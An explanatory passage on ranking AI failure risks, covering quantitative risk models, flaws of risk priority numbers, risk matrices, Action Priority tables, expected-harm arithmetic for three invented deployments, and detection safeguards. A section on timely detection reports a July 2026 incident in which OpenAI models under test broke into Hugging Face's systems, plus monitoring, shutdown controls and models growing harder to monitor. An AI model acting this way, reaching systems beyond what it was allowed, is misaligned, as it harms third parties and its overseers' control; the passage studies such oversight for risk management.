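A quantitative risk model can give a more specific answer than a survey about mitigation in general. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the path from an AI system to a harm into steps and estimate each one separately. For cyberattacks, the calculation is

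Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps worked. The model first estimates the damage with little or no AI use, then how much more AI adds.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs $1 million. An attack has three steps: finding a target, getting into its network and avoiding detection for long enough to steal something. All the figures here are invented.

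| Situation | Find target | Get in | Avoid detection | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | $9 million |
| AI helps with every step | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | $57 million |
| Safeguard stops AI from helping to find targets | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | $54 million |
| Safeguard stops AI from helping to avoid detection | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.02 | $11.4 million |

Attackers could already find targets easily, so a safeguard at that step prevents only $3 million of damage. Avoiding detection was the bottleneck, and a safeguard there prevents $45.6 million. A developer with time to build only one should choose the second, unless it would cost far more or be much easier to get around.

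Real estimates are much less certain than these, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each input. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every input and calculates the damage. This gives a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. A team could run the simulation with and without a safeguard and see how far the range moves. If the two ranges mostly overlap, the team should find out more before relying on the safeguard.

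The estimates for each step can draw on test results. Experts might judge, for instance, that a model with a certain score on a hacking test would double an attacker's chance of getting into a network. If a safeguard lowers the model's score, the team can recalculate the damage. But there is little data on actual harm from AI to check such judgments against, and a calculation with many steps can look more scientific than the guesses behind it. Attackers may also respond to a safeguard by switching to another AI system or another kind of attack, so a calculation that holds everything else fixed will probably overstate the benefit.

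Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that develop through a chain of effects, such as disruption to the job market. The slow harm in deployment C poses a similar problem. Each time the character agrees with the man about his sister, the man may become more likely to raise the subject again and less likely to talk to anyone who would disagree. The chances at each step would keep changing, so a model that treated them as constant could badly underestimate how much an early interruption would help.

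## Combining the factors into a ranking

Once a team has scored each failure for each use and group of users, it has to combine the scores into a ranking. The usual method, the risk priority number (RPN), is quick and makes the team consider severity, occurrence and detection together, but it can put failures in the wrong order.

### What is wrong with the RPN

Like finishing places in a race, the three scores show order but not the size of the gaps, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes several further problems that Bowles had pointed out in an engineering journal in 2004.

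The RPN looks more precise than it is. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, and the highest is 1,000 while the next is 900. An RPN of 60 can come from 24 different combinations, so a team that sees only the 60 can't tell a deadly failure from a trivial one.

Adding one point to a score can also raise the RPN by different amounts, depending on the other two scores. Suppose one failure scores 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, while another scores 8, 3 and 8. Both have an RPN of 192. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the first RPN rises to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 but the second only to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. The less severe failure now ranks higher.

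A third problem is that the calculation treats the factors as independent. In deployment C, the companion app, the most isolated users suffer most from a failure and also have nobody to notice it. For example, a failure might score 2 for both severity and detection among the half of users who have close friends, and 8 for both among the isolated half, with occurrence at 5 for everyone. Each factor then averages 5 across all users, which gives an RPN of 125. That figure describes neither group, because the RPN is 20 for users with close friends and 320 for isolated users.

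*Probability Distribution of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2025) proposes a statistical model that allows the three scores to depend on each other. The model fitted the data, including a set of AI risk assessments, better than the alternatives. That supports the objection, but describing the scores more accurately doesn't necessarily help people choose what to fix. Scoring each group separately, as described earlier, is a simpler remedy.

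### Whether the scores match real failures

There is little evidence on whether FMEA scores are accurate. Shebl and colleagues tested them at two English teaching hospitals, where two teams had separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' worksheets with three years of incident reports.

Of 22 comparable incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. The teams' scores for severity and probability did not correlate significantly with those in the reports. The teams rated the severity of most failures between 5 and 7 out of 10, whereas the staff who reported incidents recorded minor harm or none.

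The difference in severity is weaker evidence against FMEA than it looks. FMEA rates the harm a failure would cause if nothing stopped it, while an incident report records what happened after someone may have stopped it. The reports are also a weak standard because hospital reporting systems catch only a small proportion of incidents. In one comparison, they detected about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reading patients' records. The FMEA study also had so few incidents that it could have missed a real correlation. The missed doses are stronger evidence against FMEA, because a scoring formula can't rank a failure that nobody has listed.

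Shebl and colleagues conclude that the team's discussion is valuable but hospitals shouldn't rely on the scores alone. They also warn that a team may try to lower its RPNs instead of making patients safer. Asking a language model to do the scoring probably won't help. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, finds that they speed up worksheet writing but score inconsistently, so people still have to check the results.

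### Occurrence scales that are too coarse

A team that uses an occurrence scale from another field may also overlook very large numbers of failures. On the radiotherapy scale that Mercolli and colleagues apply to AI, the lowest band covers frequencies below 0.01% and the highest covers those above 5%. This is reasonable in a clinic, because with 50 patients a day, a rate of 0.01% means about one failure every 200 days.

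At 100 million uses a day, the same rate means

100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000 failures a day

A failure that happens just under 10,000 times a day therefore gets the same lowest occurrence score as one with a rate of one in a billion, which would happen about once every ten days. Some industrial scales have a lower bottom band. In the example from Reliamag's trade guide *How to Perform FMEA*, that band covers rates of less than 1 in 1,500,000, which could still mean up to 67 failures a day.

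The simplest solution is to score failures by how many occur per day or year, using bands that each cover a tenfold range. The team should write down which event it is counting. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability of harm may be tiny if the event is "this conversation causes harm" but high if it is "some conversation causes harm this year". A minor but common failure can therefore look like a low risk under the first definition and a high risk under the second.

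Sometimes a team has no data on how often a failure occurs. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores the ways an AI test can mislead people, starts every failure at a likelihood of 1.0 and lowers it only for mitigations. This is safer than the Canadian questionnaire's rule of choosing the lowest-scoring answer when in doubt, but it doesn't show which of two unmeasured failures is more common.

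### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The team finds the cell for each failure and reads off a level such as low, medium or high. The matrix is easy to understand at a glance, and it keeps severity visible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the purpose of estimating likelihood and severity as judging whether a risk is acceptable, and a matrix suits that purpose.

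It is less reliable for putting risks in order, because everything depends on where the bands begin and end. Suppose a matrix calls a failure "likely" if its chance is at least 1% a year, and "major" if it would cost between $1,000 and $10,000. One failure has a 0.9% chance of costing $9,000 and another has a 1.1% chance of costing $1,100. Both are major but only the second is likely, so the matrix ranks it higher. The expected costs are:

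- First failure: 0.009 × $9,000 = $81
- Second failure: 0.011 × $1,100 = $12.10

The matrix ranks the smaller risk first, even though the other is almost seven times as large.

Some schemes also use a risk's level to choose the response. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) recommends avoiding the highest risks, transferring high ones, reducing low ones and accepting the lowest. Under this rule, a company would insure itself against a high risk even if it could reduce that risk cheaply. The response should depend on what works against the risk, since the level only shows how much the risk matters.

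### Action Priority tables

Carmakers have largely replaced the RPN with a table. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the VDA, the German car industry's association, published a joint FMEA handbook. Its table assigns each combination of severity, occurrence and detection a High, Medium or Low Action Priority, giving the most weight to severity and the least to detection.

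*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) condenses the tables into a single grid, and some results from that grid are below. The last two rows are the residual scores from deployment A, the coding assistant, for agreeing that an insecure library encrypts passwords and for writing code in an inconsistent style.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
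|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 | Medium |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 | Low |

The table separates failures with equal RPNs, and it puts the password problem above the untidy code. If the table rates a failure High, the team must act or record a strong reason why the existing controls are enough. For a Medium, the team should do one or the other, and for a Low, doing so is optional. The levels rank actions and don't measure the size of the risk. In a correction to the handbook, AIAG (2020) states that the Action Priority stays the same if nobody acts.

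Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to test how much work the method creates. A rule requiring action on any RPN of at least 100 led to 5,141 actions. Acting on every High and Medium led to about the same number, and acting only on the Highs led to 3,199. These numbers will vary in practice because real worksheets don't contain every combination equally often. The simulation also can't show whether the method picks the right failures, because the failures were simulated and caused no harm.

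The tables have two weaknesses for AI. They give little weight to detection, although many AI failures are silent, and a one-point disagreement about severity can move a failure from Low, which requires no action, to Medium, which does. For example, the companion agreeing that a man's sister despises him has a severity of 6, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 10, which the tables rate Low. If the team raises severity to 7 because the estrangement may be permanent, the rating becomes Medium.

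Second, the grid in Barsalou gives a Low to any failure with an occurrence of 1, even if its severity is 10 and nobody would detect it. This contradicts Reliamag's guide, which states that a severity of 9 or 10 always means High. In a car factory, an occurrence of 1 may mean that the design makes the failure impossible. But if a chatbot company combined these tables with the radiotherapy occurrence scale, it could give a Low to a fatal failure that happens 9,000 times a day.

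### Weighted sums and severity thresholds

Another option is to add the scores instead of multiplying them. *CART* (2026), a method for attacking language models to find their faults, rates each failure on its severity, how widely its damage would spread, how reliably testers can reproduce it and how confident the automated judge is. It multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. The weights depend on the deployment, so severity might count for more in a consumer product and the spread of damage for more in a business system.

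Making the weights explicit is a good idea, but adding ratings has much the same problem as multiplying them, because a harmless failure can outrank a deadly one by rating high on the other factors. Suppose severity has a weight of 0.4 and the three other factors 0.2 each, with every rating converted to a scale of up to 5. A deadly failure rated 5 for severity and 1, 1 and 2 on the other factors gets 2.8, while a harmless one rated 1 for severity and 5 on each of the others gets 3.4.

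A severity threshold prevents a large number of minor failures, such as untidy code, from outranking a possible death. Before calculating anything, the team decides that it must address every failure above a certain level of harm, such as permanent injury, and takes those failures out of the ordinary ranking. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adds that the initial list should include severe outcomes that have never happened, because otherwise the team may overlook them.

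Like the military's worst-case rule, the threshold only works if the team specifies the use and the users. The team also needs another method to decide which failures above the threshold to address first, and how much to spend on one that is severe but very rare.

### Expected harm in three deployments

The most informative method, when a team has enough data, is to estimate the harm itself. For one failure in one product,

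Harm per day = N × p × [v·s₁ + (1 − v)·s₀] × (1 − m)

Here N is the number of conversations a day, p is the share of them in which the failure happens, and v is the share with vulnerable users. Each failure does s₁ units of harm to a vulnerable user and s₀ to anyone else, and m is the share of failures that someone or something stops in time.

Here, one unit is the harm a typical failure does to an ordinary user, such as an hour lost. Unlike severity scores, these units are meant to be proportional to harm, so 100 units should be 100 times as bad as one.

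Suppose the developer of the model behind all three deployments wants to know where the model's tendency to agree with false beliefs matters most. All the numbers are invented, and the products get more use than in the earlier examples.

| | A: coding assistant | B: general chatbot | C: companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day (N) | 50,000 | 100 million | 200,000 |
| Failure rate (p) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
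| Vulnerable share (v) | Not relevant | 0.3% | 30% |
| Harm to a vulnerable user (s₁) | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm to another user (s₀) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped in time (m) | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Harm per day | 50 | 64,850 | 24,560 |
| Harm per conversation | 0.001 | 0.00065 | 0.123 |

For C, the calculation goes like this:

1. Failures a day: 200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000
2. Average harm per failure: (0.3 × 100) + (0.7 × 1) = 30.7
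3. Harm per day after safeguards: 1,000 × 30.7 × 0.8 = 24,560

The ranking is B, C, A by total harm and C, A, B by harm per conversation. The chatbot does the least harm per conversation but the most overall because it has 500 times as many conversations as the companion.

Ranking by harm per person also gives the second order, at least on plausible assumptions. Suppose A has 1,000 users who each have 50 conversations a day, B has 50 million users who each have two, and C has 50,000 who each have four. The average user suffers 0.05 units of harm a day in A, 0.0013 in B and 0.49 in C.

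The companion in C does more serious harm than the chatbot in B, which is 500 times its size. In C, safeguards miss 240 failures a day with vulnerable users, which do 24,000 units of harm. In B, they miss about 150, which do 15,000 units. B comes first only because its tens of thousands of minor failures add another 49,850 units of harm, spread across ordinary users.

Like the RPN, the formula assumes that the model fails equally often with everyone. Sharma and colleagues' findings on vulnerable users suggest that it may not. If B's failure rate tripled for vulnerable users and stayed the same for others, its total would rise from 64,850 to 94,850. A team can correct this by doing the calculation separately for each group. The harm that builds up slowly as a model agrees with a user for months still needs its own row.

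### Adding the cost of a fix

Neither order shows what the developer should do next. Suppose it has one team and two possible projects. Two months of work on C would reduce its harm by 80%, while six months on B would reduce its harm by 10%. The reduction in daily harm for each month of work is:

- C: 24,560 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 9,824
- B: 64,850 × 0.1 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,081

The team should start with C, even though B does more harm in total. If it fixes C first, that fix will have been working for six months by the time both projects are finished, and will have prevented about 3.5 million units of harm. If it fixes B first, that fix will have been working for only two months and will have prevented about 390,000.

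The estimate of how well the fix works could be badly wrong without changing this decision, because the work on C would only have to reduce C's harm by about 9% to be as good a use of time as the work on B.

The least certain input is probably s₁. Nobody can measure whether a failure that makes a lonely man lose his sister is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as one that wastes an hour of someone's time. The table shows what happens to B and C when only this number changes.

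| Harm to a vulnerable user (s₁) | Total in B | Total in C | Saved per month of work on B | Saved per month of work on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51,350 | 2,960 | 856 | 1,184 |
| 100 | 64,850 | 24,560 | 1,081 | 9,824 |
| 1,000 | 199,850 | 240,560 | 3,331 | 96,224 |

The order by total harm depends on how bad the harm is, and reasonable people disagree about that. C overtakes B above about 548 units, but work on C remains the better choice as long as s₁ is more than about 6.5. The developer can therefore decide what to do without settling the disagreement, which is a good reason to vary the inputs before arguing about them.

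### The ethical case for each order

People could agree on every number in these tables and still disagree about the ranking.

The case for ranking by total harm is that everyone's suffering matters equally, whichever product they use, so if B harms more people, the developer should care about more people. The usual objection is that under this ranking, enough small harms will always outweigh a terrible one. On the numbers above, 100 people who each lose an hour count for as much as one man who loses his sister, and many people would say his loss is worse however many people lost an hour.

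One argument for ranking by harm per person is that a company owes each user a reasonably safe product. A user of C faces a far higher risk than a user of B, and C's small user base does not reduce that risk. But this ranking ignores how many people are affected, so it would put an app with ten users ahead of one with ten million if the smaller app's average user were in slightly more danger.

Ranking by severity, as the United Nations' Guiding Principles do, gives the strongest protection to the people with the most to lose. It fits the view that some harms are too serious to weigh against inconvenience. However, a company that ranks this way might spend years on one grave but very unlikely failure while thousands of people suffer moderate harm it could have prevented.

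The case for ranking by harm prevented per month of work is that staff time is limited, and spending it less effectively means more harm to users. However, this approach favours people whose problems take less work to solve. If vulnerable users' problems took more work, they might wait indefinitely through no fault of their own.

A team can put failures above a severity threshold first and rank the rest by harm prevented per month of work. It should report total harm and harm per person alongside the ranking, so that whoever approves it can see who will have to wait. This won't satisfy someone who thinks only total harm matters, but it avoids the worst results of each rule.

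### How much time is left

None of these methods asks how long the team has to act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its November report is about AI risks to whole societies. It sorts situations by two things:

- Urgency, which depends on whether harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how much time remains to intervene effectively.
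- Potential consequences, which depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

Together they give four typical situations, each with its own priority.

| | Limited consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly, stop the spread and warn people | Test for dangers before release and keep ways to intervene, such as human takeover or shutdown |
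| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Fraud with cloned voices might belong at the top left and the gradual effect of AI on jobs at the bottom right. The untidy code in deployment A belongs at the bottom left until a growing number of similar incidents, or use in a more important setting, prompts the team to reassess it.

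A worksheet should also have a column for the time left to intervene. Suppose the company behind C plans an update on Friday that will let the character bring up old conversations unprompted. In testing, the character keeps returning to beliefs it has already endorsed, including the one about the man's sister. An engineer could switch the feature off today in an hour. Nobody has the feature yet, so its expected harm per day is zero, and a ranking by daily harm would put it last despite the Friday deadline.

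The scheme deliberately sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences. The World Internet Conference describes its judgments as qualitative comparisons based on public evidence and recommends reviewing them regularly. This avoids false precision when there is little data, but two careful teams could put the same failure in different boxes. For instance, the companion's damage to family relationships is lasting and hard to reverse but affects few people, and it isn't clear which of those facts should determine its box. The scheme also doesn't say whether a fast, local problem should come before a slow, widespread one, so it is more useful for choosing the kind of response than for deciding which failure to address first.

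### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the missing numbers. Engineers developed it for nuclear power and spaceflight. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster and estimate the probability of each. In a nuclear plant, this shows which combinations of faults could damage the reactor core and where a safety measure would help most. Murray and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, described earlier, works in a similar way.

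*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to general-purpose AI. Assessors start with features of the system, such as its abilities, its specialist knowledge and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from potential harms to the features that would make them possible. They then estimate likelihood and severity in bands that each cover roughly a tenfold range, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

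The main advantage over the RPN is that the results are absolute. An estimate of between one and ten serious injuries a year can be compared with an estimate for another product or with a regulator's limit, whereas an RPN of 240 has meaning only within its own worksheet. Aviation rules, for example, can require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

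Traditional PRA fits AI badly, however. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that it assumes engineers can identify most failures in advance, but a language model in open-ended use can fail in ways that hide the error. Engineers can also combine the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can split a neural network into parts like these, and that an update may change how it behaves. The tenfold bands are used partly because a single precise probability would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

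Estimates can still be biased when they are sorted into broad bands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a failure that was recently in the news and neglect more common ones. It also describes statistical tools, such as Bayesian networks, for factors that depend on each other, though these tools become complex to build for large systems. A full assessment is probably worth the effort for the developer of a widely used model, but too much work for a small company deciding which of twenty faults to fix this month.

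Even a small company can use the bands. If each one covers a tenfold range, the coding assistant (A), at 50 units of harm a day, falls between 10 and 100, while the chatbot (B), at 64,850, and the companion (C), at 24,560, both fall between 10,000 and 100,000. The developer can be fairly sure that the coding assistant does much less harm than the other two, but the inputs are so rough that it has little reason to conclude that the chatbot does more than the companion. It can compare the fixes for those two instead.

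## When a severe but rare and well-detected failure can rank lower

Some failures could kill a user but rarely happen, and a safeguard stops nearly all that do. Suppose a small company runs a general chatbot like deployment B, but with 10,000 conversations a day instead of 100 million. Its worksheet has two rows for cases where the chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. In the first, the user thinks a fatal dose of a painkiller is safe, but a separate program checks every answer before the user sees it and blocks dangerous doses. In the second, the user wrongly thinks an expense is tax-deductible and later pays a penalty.

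| The chatbot agrees that | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fatal dose is safe | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| an expense is tax-deductible | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 | Medium |

The last column comes from the full Action Priority table in Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. Both methods put the tax error first, even though the Action Priority table gives the most weight to severity. However, the fatal dose would move from Low straight to High if its occurrence score were 4 instead of 2.

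### Why the fatal dose can come second

The case for this order is that the safeguard already works and the team can prevent more harm elsewhere. Say the chatbot endorses a fatal dose in 1 conversation in 10 million, and the program catches 99% of those answers. The number that get through is

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a day

or one in about 274 years. The tax error happens in 1 conversation in 1,000, and users notice half of these errors before they file, which leaves five a day. If a month of work would halve that number, it would spare about 900 people a year a penalty. A month of work on the fatal dose, even if it made the program perfect, would prevent one dangerous answer in 274 years.

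The fatal answer would have to be 250,000 times as bad as the tax error to justify spending that month on it. If the average penalty is $500, the company would have to value preventing one fatal answer at more than $125 million, and that much money could probably save many lives in other ways.

A lower priority for new work doesn't justify removing the safeguard. Without the program, the detection score would be 10, the RPN would be 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, and the Action Priority would be High. The fatal dose would then rank first under both methods, and a dangerous answer would reach a user about every three years.

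Someone will probably still suggest removing the safeguard, because checking every answer costs money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The worksheet should therefore keep the inherent score beside the residual one and name the person who maintains the safeguard.

The same rates look very different in a larger service:

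| Conversations a day | Share caught | Dangerous answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | One in about 274 years |
| 100 million | 99% | About 36 a year |
| 100 million | 90% | 365 a year |

A fall in detection from 99% to 90% sounds modest, but it means ten times as many missed failures.

The two rows stay in the same order as the company grows, but growth affects whether it can leave the fatal dose problem unfixed. A month of work that would probably have saved nobody at the small company might save dozens of people a year at the large one. The large company can also work on both problems at once, so it has little excuse for delaying either.

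Even in the small company, the lower rank is justified only under these conditions:

- The team has measured how rare the failure is.
- The safeguard catches the failure before it does harm.
- Someone, or some automatic control, can act on the alarm.
- The safeguard and the chatbot don't fail for the same reason.
- One missed failure can do only limited or reversible harm.

### Measuring something that rare

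The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how much testing a claim of rarity needs. If n independent trials produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from the chance of a clean result. At a true rate of p, the chance that all n trials go well is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives

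pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

To support a rate of 1 in 10 million, the team therefore needs about

3 ÷ (1/10,000,000) = 30 million clean trials

The small company would need more than eight years to have that many conversations, while a service with 100 million a day would need about seven hours. But a real conversation counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the program can't recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, the company's records will look clean however often that kind occurs. A model update also weakens the evidence.

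There is a cheaper way if the team can split the rate into two parts. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is about painkiller doses. An overall rate of 1 in 10 million then means that the chatbot fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations on that subject:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The team could support that with about 3,000 clean trials on doses instead of 30 million on everything. It would also need evidence for the 1 in 10,000, and those trials would miss fatal doses that come up unexpectedly, for example while the chatbot helps with a crime novel. The forecasting methods described earlier can also reduce testing, but their estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, which could turn 274 years into 27.

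The team also has to test the safeguard. To show that the program misses fewer than 1% of fatal answers, testers would have to plant about 300 and the program would have to catch them all. If they planted only 30 and it caught them all, they could show only that it catches at least about 90%, which in the large service could mean 365 missed failures a year.

The carmakers' FMEA handbook is similarly strict about untested detection. A correction by AIAG gives a new, unproven test method a detection score of 7. With a score of 7 instead of 2, the fatal dose would be rated High instead of Low, so a team that follows the handbook can't get the lower rating just by installing a promising but unproven detector.

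### Catching the failure in time

A program that reviewed conversations overnight might find as many fatal answers as one that blocks them, but some users would have taken the tablets by then, so its detection would do little to lower the failure's ranking.

An incident in July 2026 shows how long detection can take. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main dates were:

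- **The weekend of 11 July:** The breach took place, according to Tom's Hardware.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. As The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains, it didn't know who was responsible.
- **20 July:** OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.
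- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on the incident.

The public therefore learned who was responsible about ten days after the breach began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The two companies differed in how well they detected the attack. Hugging Face noticed it and ended it two days later, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which was in the best position to stop its own models, took more than a week to link them to the attack.

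A single incident can't show how long such delays usually last, but it is a good reason to record in the worksheet how long it takes to notice a failure, to find out which system caused it and to stop it. Companies tend to advertise the time it takes to stop a failure. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That speed would save little time if nobody realised for nine days that an instruction was needed. OpenAI also stops training work automatically when its monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. This may be the more important safeguard because it doesn't have to wait for a person.

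### Too many alarms

People can act on an alarm only if they have time to look at it. Suppose the program in the large service wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, which sounds like a low error rate. Each day it would raise about

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 false alarms

for some 10 true cases. Only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each, the company would need more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Someone who has dismissed thousands of false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real one.

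The company can instead block every flagged answer automatically. This protects the ten users but denies 100,000 others a harmless answer, so automatic blocking needs its own row in the worksheet. Making the program less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more fatal answers through. This is why OpenAI accepts some false alarms when it monitors for users in distress.

A second, more careful check of the flagged answers might be a good compromise. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms, only 1,000 a day would remain. But if it also wrongly cleared 1% of the real cases, the fatal answers that got through would double, from about 36 to 73 a year.

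The small company has an easier task because it gets only about ten false alarms a day, which one employee could check. However, a real case would come up only about once in 1,000 days, so she might well leave the job before seeing one. The company can keep reviewers alert by occasionally planting a fatal answer and recording whether they catch it.

### When the safeguard has the same fault

The calculations so far assume that the program is equally likely to catch any fatal answer. That may be false if the program and the chatbot rely on the same information. Suppose a fifth of the fatal answers come from wrong figures in a medicines database, and the program uses that database to check them. It would then catch none of those answers and 99% of the rest:

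0.8 × 0.99 = 79.2%

In the large service, about 760 fatal answers a year would get through instead of 36. A test with planted errors wouldn't reveal the problem if the testers took the correct doses from the same database. The obvious remedy is to check answers against a different source. A second language model is a weaker check, because it may have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

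Detection can also get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI has an interest in how governments regulate monitoring, but the claim is more credible because it admits a weakness in the company's own position. A team that gave a failure a detection score of 2 with last year's model should test detection again before using that score for a new model.

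### How much one missed failure could do

A wrong answer about a painkiller would probably kill one person at most, while a failure that helped someone release a dangerous virus might kill a million. But the severity scale stops at 10, so the virus failure would also have an RPN of 40 if its occurrence and detection scores were the same.

The expected number of deaths shows the difference. If one failure gets through every 274 years, the averages are:

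- One death per failure: 1 ÷ 274 ≈ 0.004 deaths a year
- A million deaths per failure: 1,000,000 ÷ 274 ≈ 3,650 deaths a year

Even in the small service, the second failure would be about 100 times as bad as the 36 fatal answers a year in the large service. It should not rank below the tax error, no matter how low its RPN is.

When harm is limited, a company also has a chance to correct its mistakes. If the painkiller failure turns out to be ten times as common as the team thought, the first death or near miss may reveal the error, and the company can withdraw medical answers that day. Learning this from a death would be terrible, but the withdrawal would prevent more. After a catastrophe, it may be too late for a correction to help. The larger and less reversible the potential harm, the less a team should rely on an estimate it can check only by waiting for the failure to happen.

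### Whether detection should count at all

Some FMEA specialists would reject this argument because they don't think good detection should lower a failure's priority. PTC's *Risk Levels* summarises the view of Paul Palady, who calls detection reactive and ranks failures by severity and occurrence alone. He plots both scores on a chart divided into regions of high, medium and low risk. An older guide, QAI's *FMEA* (1997), calls for action to eliminate the causes of failures with a severity of 9 or 10, and describes improving the detection score as the "last option".

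There are good reasons to repair the cause of a failure even when detection is good. A chatbot that doesn't endorse fatal doses is safe even when the detector crashes, whereas relying on the detector requires it to work every time. If good detection always lowers a failure's priority, a company may also keep adding checks and never repair the cause.

But the argument is much weaker against a program that blocks a harmful answer before the user sees it than against an alarm that comes after the harm. A blocked answer does the user no more harm than one the chatbot never wrote. Ignoring detection would also give two equally severe and common failures the same rank, even if a safeguard stops 99% of one and nobody would notice the other.

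It also would not necessarily change the order here. Multiplying severity by occurrence gives 10 × 2 = 20 for the fatal dose and 5 × 6 = 30 for the tax error. On Palady's chart, the order would depend on where the team drew the lines between the regions.

### Keeping catastrophe out of the ordinary ranking

Another objection is that a possible catastrophe should never have to compete with tax errors. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) want companies to consider catastrophic risks explicitly in their risk assessments. They quote an early NIST paper on the need to pay attention to the combined risk from "low probability, high consequence effects" of AI. They are concerned that many industries may rely on the same general-purpose model, so a single fault could cause serious failures in several industries at once.

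This is a good reason for a severity threshold, but a threshold doesn't have to mean that every severe failure gets the next month of work. The painkiller failure is above any sensible threshold because it could kill someone. The team must therefore show before release that the failure meets all five conditions for a lower rank, and must keep the evidence up to date. Its engineers can then reasonably spend the next month on the tax error. If any condition stops holding, the painkiller failure goes back to the top.

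A failure that could kill a million people can't meet the condition about limited harm, so it should stay at the top even if the team thinks it is extremely unlikely. The downside is that the team may spend years guarding against something that would never have happened.

### What frontier developers do

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use severity thresholds for a small number of extreme risks. Their frameworks list capabilities that could lead to severe harm, rather than ranking individual failures. When a model has one of these capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the frameworks call for stronger safeguards. A developer therefore doesn't have to wait for an incident, or know how likely one is, before it acts.

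The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that developers give a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, detection can be part of that argument. But the developer must detect violations quickly, act on them and make a strong case that users can't reliably get around the safeguards. These requirements are close to the conditions for the painkiller failure.

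Anthropic also promises to maintain or strengthen its existing protections against such weapons and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports must assess the risk remaining after mitigations and disclose noteworthy changes to the safeguards. This makes it harder to quietly weaken a safeguard just because nothing has gone wrong lately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models.

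Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first assesses what a model could do without safeguards, then the risk that remains with them in place. To decide whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often similar incidents have happened and how severe they were.

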